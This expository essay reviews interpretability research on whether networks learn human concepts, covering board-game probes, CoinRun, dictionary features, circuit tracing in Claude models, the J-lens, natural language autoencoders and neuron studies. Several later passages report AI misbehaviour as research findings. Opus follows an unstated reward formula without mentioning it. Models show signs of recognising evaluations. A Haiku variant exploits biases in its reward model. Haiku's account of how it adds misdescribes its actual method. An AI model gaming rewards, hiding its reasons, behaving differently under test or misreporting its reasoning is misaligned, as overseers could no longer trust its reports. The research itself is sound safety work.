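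Othello-GPT receives only the list of moves, so to predict legal moves reliably it has to infer which discs lie where. Li's team probed its activations for this information. This is a more basic test than the AlphaZero study's, because AlphaZero receives the position of every piece as input.

One version of Othello-GPT trained on games from human championships, and the other trained on about 178 times as many games made of random legal moves. The team used both linear probes, which compute weighted sums, and nonlinear probes, which are small networks that can detect information a weighted sum can't.

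| | Championship games | Random games | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in training | About 112,000 | 20 million | None |
| Top prediction is an illegal move | 5.17% | 0.01% | 93.29% |
| Squares misread by the best linear probe | 23.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Squares misread by the best nonlinear probe | 9.4% | 1.7% | 25.4% |

The board was much easier to read from the network trained on random games than from the one trained on expert games. The random-game network also used its board to make predictions. When the researchers edited the activations so that the probe read a disc as the other colour, the predictions changed to fit the new board. They averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

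The championship version may have done worse simply because it had so few games, so this result may not count against the human-data hypothesis. Predicting random games is also a different task from predicting expert ones. When every legal move is equally likely, the best prediction is the set of legal moves, which requires an accurate representation of the board. An expert plays only a few of the legal moves, so a network can predict expert games fairly well from common habits and sequences.

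The probes also tested only for the positions of discs. The championship version may have represented strategy, which would not have helped the random-games version predict moves. Li and colleagues found some evidence of this by changing each version's internal representation of one square at a time. The random-games version's predictions depended almost entirely on the squares that made a move legal, while the championship version's predictions also depended on many other squares.

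The linear probes failed because they looked for black and white discs, as Karvonen (2024) explains in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. A follow-up study, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), looked instead for the discs of the player to move and those of the opponent, and found that a weighted sum could recover the board from the same network. A poor probe score can therefore mean that the researchers chose the wrong version of a concept. The new method worked on the network trained on random games but gave poor results on the one trained on human games.

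Later work suggests that the result does not depend on one architecture. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of various designs on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. The models also learned very similar features of the board.

### More human games, and a concept about people

Karvonen suspected that the championship version of Othello-GPT had been trained on too little data, and trained a similar network on 16 million human chess games from Lichess. That is about 120 times as many games as in the larger of the two collections used for the championship data. The network, often called Chess-GPT, reads the written record of a game one character at a time and predicts the next character.

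A linear probe identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% in an untrained network. Karvonen also deleted a piece from the network's internal board while leaving the written record unchanged. Without this edit, only about 41% of the network's moves were legal on the altered board, mostly because it tried to move the missing piece. With the edit, 92% were legal. Human games can therefore produce a readable and usable board, so a shortage of data is a likely reason for the weaker Othello result. Training Othello-GPT on 112,000 random games would test this directly by showing whether its board becomes equally hard to read.

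Chess-GPT also represents how good the players are. A probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. A player's strength helps to predict their next move, but AlphaZero always trains against itself, so it gains little from estimating a human rating.

The skill estimate affects how Chess-GPT plays. In games that began with 20 random moves, it scored 16.7% against Stockfish at a weak setting. Adding a "high skill" direction to its activations raised this to 43.2%. The random openings probably made the games look like beginners' games, so the network predicted beginners' moves. As with Maia-2, a network that imitates people can play worse than its internal information allows.

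Here, training on human data gave the model an extra concept, but that concept is about the people who made the data rather than the game. The same may well be true of text, where predicting the next word often depends on who is writing.

### Perfect play without concepts

Good play does not always require concepts. An endgame tablebase is a file that lists the result of every possible chess position with only a few pieces left. A program builds it by working backwards from positions where the game is over. A player who follows it never makes a mistake in these endgames, but nothing in the file corresponds to king safety or a strong pawn structure.

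Tablebases are a counterexample to any version of the domain-structure hypothesis on which skill alone guarantees human concepts. Self-play training rewards a network for its results, so it gives no reward for keeping a representation that doesn't affect them. A network that came close to perfect play might therefore gradually replace concepts that people recognise with something more like a tablebase's list of answers.

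The championship version of Othello-GPT trained on better moves and had a less readable board, but it never learned the rules properly. About one in twenty of its top predictions was illegal. It is therefore not an early example of a model that mastered the game and then stopped representing the board.

The main reply to the objection is that a list works only when it can hold every case. Chess has far too many positions for that, and AlphaZero has to handle new ones with a fixed number of weights, so it needs features that are useful across many positions, such as king safety. This reply supports only a narrower hypothesis, that a system tends to find useful concepts when it cannot rely on memory alone. It doesn't guarantee that people have those concepts or could learn them. It also gives little reason to expect useful concepts in narrow tasks, where a large network may be able to memorise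 most of what it needs.

### Variety in the training data

Researchers can use the video game CoinRun to watch a network move from memorising to generalising. The game assembles its levels at random from a fixed set of parts, so researchers can choose how many different levels an agent trains on. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton's team chose seven numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000, and trained two agents for each. Two researchers then judged whether each of eight features per agent consistently picked out the same kind of object, and whether its effect on the agent's estimate of success made sense.

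The table shows averages over both agents and, for the features, both researchers:

| Levels in training | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, but one trained on only 100 levels failed more than a third of new ones. It seems to have used irrelevant background objects to memorise how long each level lasts. In this respect it resembled a tablebase. Memorising thousands of levels is much harder, so an agent trained on that many does better if it can recognise a buzzsaw wherever one appears.

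The ratings are rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other only 8.75%. The researchers weren't told how many levels each agent had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from graphs of its behaviour, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Still, these flaws alone are unlikely to explain a rise from about 20% to about 84%.

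The kind of variety seems to matter too. CoinRun changes the layout of its levels but not the look of its objects or the rules. The team found interpretable features mainly in the layer that detects objects. Earlier layers seemed to have memorised particular combinations of colours, and later ones mixed objects in ways that were hard to decipher.

None of the agents in this experiment learned from human play, and the game's human-designed objects and rules were the same for all of them. Only the number of training levels differed. Variety in the training data, rather than its human origin, could therefore plausibly explain legible features.

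Variety could also explain much of what happened in the board games. Twenty million random Othello games contain far more different positions than 112,000 championship games, in which good players avoid most of the possible moves. Chess-GPT's 16 million human games are varied because there are so many of them and they come from a wide range of players. Self-play keeps producing new positions, and AlphaZero adds randomness to its moves for that purpose. But variety can make a concept worth learning only if the concept helps with the task, and strategy doesn't help a network that learns only to predict random Othello games.

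Language models are trained on text that is varied and written by people. To separate the effects of these two properties, researchers need data that is similarly varied but not written by people, such as protein and genome sequences.

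## Human-readable features in language models

If training on human data makes networks easier to interpret, the effect should be clearest in language models, because people wrote most of the text they learn from. Researchers have found many features in these models that anyone can describe in plain words. But people also find text easy to read, and that, rather than anything about the network, may partly explain why these features are easy to describe.

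### Dictionaries instead of neurons

A neuron is a single unit inside a layer, and its activation is one number. Early attempts to understand language models neuron by neuron went badly, as Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

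Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons has to spread each concept over many neurons. Sparse dictionaries offered a way to separate these concepts. Anthropic applied one to the one-layer model in 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The company set this feature to an artificially high level and let the public chat with the altered model, which kept bringing the bridge into conversations about other things. The Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* uses this example to introduce the method.

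That clearly demonstrates steering, but it shows little about what the feature does at its normal strength or how features combine to produce an answer.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such combinations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They gave it the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Haiku might do the same, or it might have memorised that sentences like this end in "Austin".

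The team trained a transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for Haiku's neurons. They kept Haiku's own attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and added correction terms for whatever the transcoder got wrong on this sentence. In the resulting copy of the network, they could calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers each later one. After discarding the links that contributed little and grouping features with similar meanings, they had a graph with these main steps:

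1. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas".
2. Features for "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital.
3. The "Texas" features and the "name a capital" features together activate features that favour the word "Austin".

A shortcut that bypasses Texas operates alongside this route.

The graph describes the copy, so after settling on the labels, the team tested the graph on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "name a capital" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "name a capital" features made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The team then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar sentence about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento", although the sentence still mentioned Dallas.

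The Sacramento result is the most convincing, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce it. The effects on intermediate features are weaker evidence, since the method of intervening guarantees some of them. The researchers also intervened strongly, suppressing a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value rather than just removing it. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes took a stronger intervention, which suggests that such features fit less naturally into this circuit.

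The Dallas sentence isn't typical either. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they estimate that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The circuit shows that a language model can reach an answer through a readable intermediate step, but not how often this happens.

Another of their cases resembles the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found in Leela. Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line that ends in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break, before Haiku writes the second line. When the team activated features for a different planned word at the line break in 25 poems, the next line ended in that word 70% of the time. They found planning features in only about half the poems they examined.

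Two networks trained on very different data have both learned to represent something several steps ahead, as the domain-structure hypothesis predicts. But both learned from examples produced by a process that plans ahead. Poets choose rhymes before they finish a line, and tree search examines future moves.

### The same features in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified 27 features that seemed independent of language. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three graphs.

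The team could change each part of the task separately. Replacing the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt made Haiku give a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. Replacing the features for small size with features for heat made it give the opposite of "hot", and replacing the features for the language changed the language of the answer. In the synonym experiment, the team had to set the features to six times their normal strength, which again pushed the network well outside its usual range.

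To find out how common shared features are, the researchers took paragraphs on many subjects, had Claude translate them, and calculated

overlap = (features active in both versions) / (features active in either version)

If the English version of a paragraph activates 60 features and the French version 50, with 40 in common, the overlap is 40/70, or about 0.57. The baseline for these scores was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language. It was higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, which don't share a script.

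A feature that responds to "small", "petit" and "小" cannot be responding to spelling. In randomised language models, dictionaries mostly find features for one token or a handful of tokens. Features shared across languages are therefore good candidates for something training produced. But they don't help much in choosing between the human-data and domain-structure hypotheses, because people wrote the text in all three languages and were describing the same world.

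### Words a model is disposed to say

Someone has to label the features in a dictionary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic released in July 2026, introduced a method that returns words directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, as

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

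Here h is a layer's activation vector. The matrix J holds the average effect, over a thousand prompts, of small changes to this layer's activations on those of the last layer, at the current position and later in the text. W is the network's final step, which gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are those that h generally makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later.

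Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the example prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude completes with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens list partway through the network. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. In another experiment, replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

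Although the patterns that the J-lens reads make up less than a tenth of the network's overall activity, Claude's multi-step reasoning dropped to almost nothing when the team deleted the most active of them throughout a text. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

Claude can hold the same fact in both a readable and an unreadable form. In a Spanish passage, replacing its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French" made Claude name French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in perfect Spanish.

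The J-lens is designed to find patterns that correspond to words, so finding words with it does not show that the network as a whole uses them. In its basic form, it can return only concepts with single-token names, and its lists for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable.

### Turning activations into sentences and back

A single word is a crude description of a vector with thousands of numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe activations in whole sentences. Their method uses two models, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the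 average of

‖h − (reconstructed h)‖²

The reconstructor learns from the original vectors, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a better reconstruction. The team measures reconstruction quality by the fraction of variance explained, which works like the r² of a probe. The systems they evaluated on three Claude models reached 0.6–0.8. A description of fewer than 500 tokens can therefore carry most of the variation in a vector, at least in the one layer each system was trained on.

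This objective doesn't reward readable text, so the two models could in principle have developed a private code. The researchers tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

However, the descriptions were readable because of the verbalizer's initial training. Before the reinforcement learning, the team trained it on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. This step alone brought the score to 0.3–0.4. In some early runs without it, the descriptions turned into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

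The descriptions also contain many false claims. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king who does not appear in it. Claims about a text's general theme are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no equivalent way to check a claim that the model suspects something.

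The team therefore used steering on the "rabbit" couplet, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. They edited the description at the line break to refer to a mouse, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

In a second test, a user asked Opus for an odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered Opus's activations with the difference between the two versions. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, and pushing the activations randomly had less effect. The edit didn't work by promoting a particular number, so this is better evidence than the couplet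 that the description captured something Opus was using. But the behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

They also checked whether the descriptions show when a model recognises a test. The descriptions suggested this in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 actual evaluations, including seven where Opus never wrote that it might be in a test. Making the tests more realistic tended to lower the rate. The descriptions therefore seem to reflect a real difference, though the percentages don't measure how strongly the model represents it.

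A dictionary can miss a concept that matters to the model because the concept is rare in the dictionary's training text. In one comparison, the researchers had AI agents investigate a version of Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. Agents using natural language autoencoders could trace its behavior to those biases without access to the model's training data. A dictionary trained on general text did not reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but apparently none for the idea that connected them.

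A dictionary only rewrites a vector as a sum, but the verbalizer is a full language model and could infer things that the activations don't contain. A fluent sentence about an activation is therefore weaker evidence of a human-readable representation than a successful probe, unless steering or another independent test supports it.

### Back to single neurons

Other researchers returned to studying neurons. Cammarata treats each neuron as having two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. He estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata acknowledges that they depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

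According to Cammarata, most neurons that seem to mix concepts developed by extending one concept to related cases. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it combines unrelated things.

The essay's result for image classifiers is more direct evidence about the effect of human data. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early classifier, were easy to interpret. When Cammarata trained versions with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were. Human-made data was evidently not enough to make the original layer easy to interpret. This suggests that architecture may be part of the reason Leela's neurons scored only 2.05 out of 5 with chess players.

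*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study for Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. Each neuron contributes its activation multiplied by a fixed vector. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active on seemingly unrelated prompts, about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about who wrote one of the Gospels, but it promotes the name "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

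They also found that a model usually keeps recalling a fact correctly until they alter many neurons. Most of these neurons represent something related to the fact, so the knowledge is spread out but still readable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the steps from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and found them in small sets of neurons. Finding a readable chain like the one from Dallas to Austin therefore doesn't require a dictionary.

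*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also by Shone and Dunlap, reports that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Readable parts and an unreadable whole

Even if every neuron has a clear function, a prediction may depend on too many of them for anyone to follow. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Goodfire's Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

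In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons but a smaller share of the neurons they have. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. The post also finds that the Qwen model Goodfire tested needs more neurons than the original figure implies, because Goodfire left one always-active group untouched and did not count it. With that group included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons.

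This doesn't refute Cammarata, whose estimate concerns what each neuron does rather than how many are at work. The reply does not test the 90% figure, though a test is planned. Keeping all of a model's predictions almost intact is also harder than explaining one answer, for which Arora and colleagues needed only small sets of neurons. But nobody can read 286,000 labels for every token, so even with readable labels, researchers still have to find the few thousand or few dozen neurons that matter for their question.

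### How to score a label

Whether neurons seem readable depends on how strictly researchers test descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe each one. Using each description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

A description that is too broad can still score well when the comparison passages are random text. Suppose a neuron responds only to Texas, but its description is "US states". If the judging model gets 50 passages about Texas and 50 random ones, one of which mentions another state, it makes one mistake and scores 99%. If the 50 comparison passages are instead all about other states, it wrongly predicts activity for all of them and scores 50%, no better than guessing.

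Tigges and colleagues therefore also used harder tests, which a vague description would be unlikely to pass. In one, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the repairable harm to the network's predictions. In another, a model used the descriptions to write text that made neurons more active than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens did.

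The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the results would hold for gibberish, for patterns that a model has to learn within a single prompt, and for prompts designed to get around its safety training. testingthewaters also suggests checking whether an explanation tells us more than reading the prompt would. A Texas feature that is active in an article about Texas fails this test, but the "spider" pattern passes.

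### Random networks and missing activity

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because they deliberately did not correct for running so many statistical tests, their standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes, dictionaries and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of untrained networks.

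The high readability scores of randomised language models and partly random dictionaries fit this warning. For randomised models, the scores may reflect structure in the text. Any passage concerns only a few of the things people write about, and a random network may largely preserve this pattern. A dictionary would then recover human concepts from the input even if the network had learned nothing.

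The chess studies dealt with a similar problem by running their probes on the raw board. The corresponding check for a language model is whether the concept is already in the prompt. The sentence about Dallas does not contain "Texas", and the question about webs does not contain "spider", yet replacing either concept changes the answer as its label predicts. An untrained network could not answer "Austin" or switch to "Sacramento". Features that pass both checks are the best evidence against the dead-salmon explanation, but researchers picked these examples, and nobody knows what share of features would pass.

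Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates, with margins of error and explicit alternatives. For the Dallas circuit, this could mean repeating the swap for every state, measuring how often it succeeds, and comparing the results with swaps of equally strong random features.

The unexplained part of a network is harder to assess. Natural language autoencoders leave 20–40% of the variance unexplained, and Lindsey and colleagues could not interpret the correction terms in their circuits. The percentage of unexplained variance doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour is unexplained. The patterns that the J-lens reads make up less than a tenth of the activity, yet multi-step reasoning depends on them, so a tool that explains 90% of the activity could still miss something essential.

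### What an observer gains from text

Anyone who can read can look at the passages that most strongly activate a feature in a language model and guess what they have in common. The equivalent for Leela is a set of chess positions, which mean little to someone who doesn't play well. Language models can label millions of text features automatically, but they also have trouble interpreting chess positions. A difference in readability scores between the two kinds of network could therefore reflect the skills of the people and models that label the features.

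Researchers can also interpret a language model's activations through its own output, because that output is text. The J-lens passes activations through the step that normally produces words, which converts them into words. Sandmann and colleagues did something similar with Leela's middle layers, but the result was moves, and they had to use Stockfish's formulas to work out which concepts those moves served. A natural language autoencoder would face an even greater obstacle in AlphaZero, because a copy of AlphaZero cannot write descriptions.

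A model that predicts text also benefits from connecting its representation of spiders to the word "spider", and the J-lens uses that connection. Anthropic found the word patterns in a model that had only learned to predict text, before any training as an assistant. Training on human text therefore seems to give a network representations tied to human words. AlphaZero may represent king safety just as clearly, but nothing in its training would connect that representation to a name.

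Labels are easier to check in chess because researchers can compare a feature with an exact rule, as Lin and colleagues did. Nobody can write such a rule for most concepts in a language model, so researchers rely on a judge, often another language model, and can accept a plausible label that misses what the feature mainly represents. The automatic description of Shone and Dunlap's neuron, for example, did not mention the name "John".

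## Language-model representations without human names

The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin in its reasoning also traced how it adds 36 and 59. They found two calculations running in parallel. Neither carries a digit, even though the model learned arithmetic from text that people wrote, which must include many explanations of carrying.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

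One pathway estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. The other pathway computes only the last digit. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two pathways give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the team asked Haiku how it got the answer, Haiku's explanation was that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. But the team found the same features active in this conversation as when Haiku was given the sum alone. The explanation described the method taught in school instead of the one Haiku had used. The researchers think Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and separately learned to add by whatever means made its predictions accurate.

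Parts of the method are familiar, since many people also know by heart that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, but Haiku uses this fact in surprising places. In one text, it had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for 6 plus 9 was active. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

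The same feature is active in tables of astronomical measurements and business costs. The team could tell what these passages have in common because they had plotted features' activity on a grid of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On this grid, a feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as regularly spaced dots.

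### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three open models store the numbers themselves. They used the same range of sums. GPT-J answered 80.5% of them correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%.

The models place each number on a line, ordered by size, and also on several circles. On a circle with a period of 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share one point, so the position on the circle gives the last digit. On a circle with a period of 2, all the even numbers share one point and all the odd numbers share the opposite one.

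A line and a circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase with ten steps to each turn. The height of a step gives the size of the number, and its direction from the centre gives the last digit. The models' version has one line and four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

activations for a ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The list in brackets has nine entries, one for the line and two for each circle. The researchers fitted a matrix, C, that maps these entries into the network's thousands of dimensions.

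Adding numbers on a circle means adding their angles, as on a clock. On the circle with a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 lies at 216 degrees and 59 at 324, ignoring full turns. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, where every number ending in 5 lies. On the circle with a period of 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so 36 lies at 129.6 degrees and 59 at 212.4. These add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. All four circles repeat after 100, so only the line can separate 95 from 195.

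To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on one sum and replaced the activations for the first number with those for another, or with approximations of them. They measured how much this raised the network's score for the new correct answer. The real activations raised it by 8.34 at the most effective layer, the nine-entry helix by 7.21, a standard nine-dimensional statistical summary by 6.13, and a polynomial curve by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result doesn't come merely from having a flexible formula.

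Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into the helix of the sum. The helix also did worse than the statistical summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, which suggests that the models also store numbers in some other form. The researchers cite a rival account, in which language models add using many small rules of thumb in individual neurons. The rough size and exact last digit that Haiku computes for a sum resemble the helix's line and its circle with a period of 10, but that evidence comes from a different model and a different tool.

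The helix's periods of 2, 5 and 10 probably reflect human text, because they suit a decimal system and people could have chosen another base. Human text doesn't seem to explain the circles, since small networks trained only on clock-style addition, where the total starts again from zero at a fixed number, also learn to place numbers on circles. The domain-structure hypothesis predicts that different networks will learn similar solutions like this, but people may use a different one.

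### Counting characters along a curve

When a document has lines of limited width, a person can see that a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a list of tokens. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Haiku decides when to start a new line. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42, so 8 remain. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with its space and full stop, and Haiku correctly breaks the line. Haiku could do this by the third line of a text for every width tested, from 15 to 150 characters.

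Ten features in Haiku track the position in the line. Each is active over a range, such as characters 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and about two are active at a time. The researchers also averaged Haiku's activations for each position from 1 to 150. These averages formed a single twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation.

Bending through six dimensions lets the curve keep neighbouring positions distinct without stretching very far or using many dimensions. On a straight line, 150 positions would either stretch over an enormous distance or lie too close together to tell apart. Giving each position its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

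Haiku represents the line's width on a second curve. An attention head rotates one curve against the other so that they match best when only a few characters remain, and several heads with different offsets refine the estimate. Haiku represents the length of the next word in directions perpendicular to those for the number of characters remaining, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

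Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that Haiku uses the first curve. By moving the activations to the point for a different count, they could change whether Haiku broke the line. Deleting the six dimensions seriously harmed its predictions only where a line break came next.

A linear probe predicts the character count with an r² of 0.985. This shows that Haiku represents the count, but it wrongly suggests that Haiku stores it along a line. The team had started with probes and made little progress because they were looking for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly. The dictionary features showed them what to look for. Automatic labels for the features might not have helped. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeats the line-breaking experiment on open models, reports that such labels often miss what the features do in counting.

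Mice have neurons that respond in much the same way, each to its own region of space. Haiku need not have learned this arrangement from human writing.

### Robins, penguins and categories

Language models' concepts can also differ from people's when both use the same ordinary words. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with human ratings from psychology experiments in the 1970s. People had rated how well 1,049 items fit 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

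The researchers sorted each model's vectors for the items into clusters and compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. Word2Vec and GloVe, much older and simpler methods that learn one vector per word, scored about the same. Much of this agreement therefore seems to come from patterns of word use in human text, as the human-data hypothesis predicts.

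The models matched people less well within categories. The team ranked the items in each category by how close their vectors were to the vector for the category's name, and compared this ranking with people's ratings of typicality. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models. This shows that the models don't store typicality as closeness to the category's name, but they could store it in some other way.

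Shani and colleagues also claim that language models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories by

L = I(X; C) + β · (average squared distance of items from the centre of their category)

with β set to 1. The first term is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. Picking out one of eight items takes 3 bits. If the items form two groups of four, knowing the group leaves 2 bits to find, so the term is 1. The second term is small when the members of a category lie close together. A lower L means a more efficient trade-off, and the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories.

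This is weak evidence about human thought. The distances are between vectors from models, and k-means, the clustering method the team used, works by making these distances small, so human categories could hardly have done better on this measure. The team also found no correlation between L and a model's score on a broad test of knowledge. The imperfect agreement on categories is more reliable evidence that the models and people organise these words differently.

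### New words for machine concepts

The Korean word *jeong* means an affection that is more than liking and less than love, is never romantic, and takes time to grow. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses it in the talk *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023) to show how hard it can be to communicate a concept between cultures. Kim argues that the gap between people and machines is probably wider, because machines don't share basics such as having a family or wanting to survive. Kim thinks researchers have misled themselves by assuming that people and machines share the same vocabulary. One popular kind of method highlights the pixels behind an image classifier's decision, and in 2018 Kim and others found that it produced nearly the same pictures for trained and randomised networks.

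*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for machine concepts. Its example is a neuron that OpenAI found in 2017 and named after sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text. Calling the neuron "sentiment" can lead people to assume that it matches the human idea, and a new word would remind them that it may differ.

One objection to new words is that existing words can describe anything if the description is long enough. People who favor new words accept that this may be true, but reply that nobody would want to define a house each time instead of using the word "house". People can also combine short words, as in "houseboat". A few sentences and a formula explain the helix, so a new word isn't necessary, but researchers who refer to it constantly do need a name.

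Another objection is that larger models will converge on human concepts. The authors answer that superhuman systems will widen the gap, because by definition they do things people don't yet know how to do. But a system can also outperform people by using familiar ideas faster or in more places, and the experiment with grandmasters could not rule this out.

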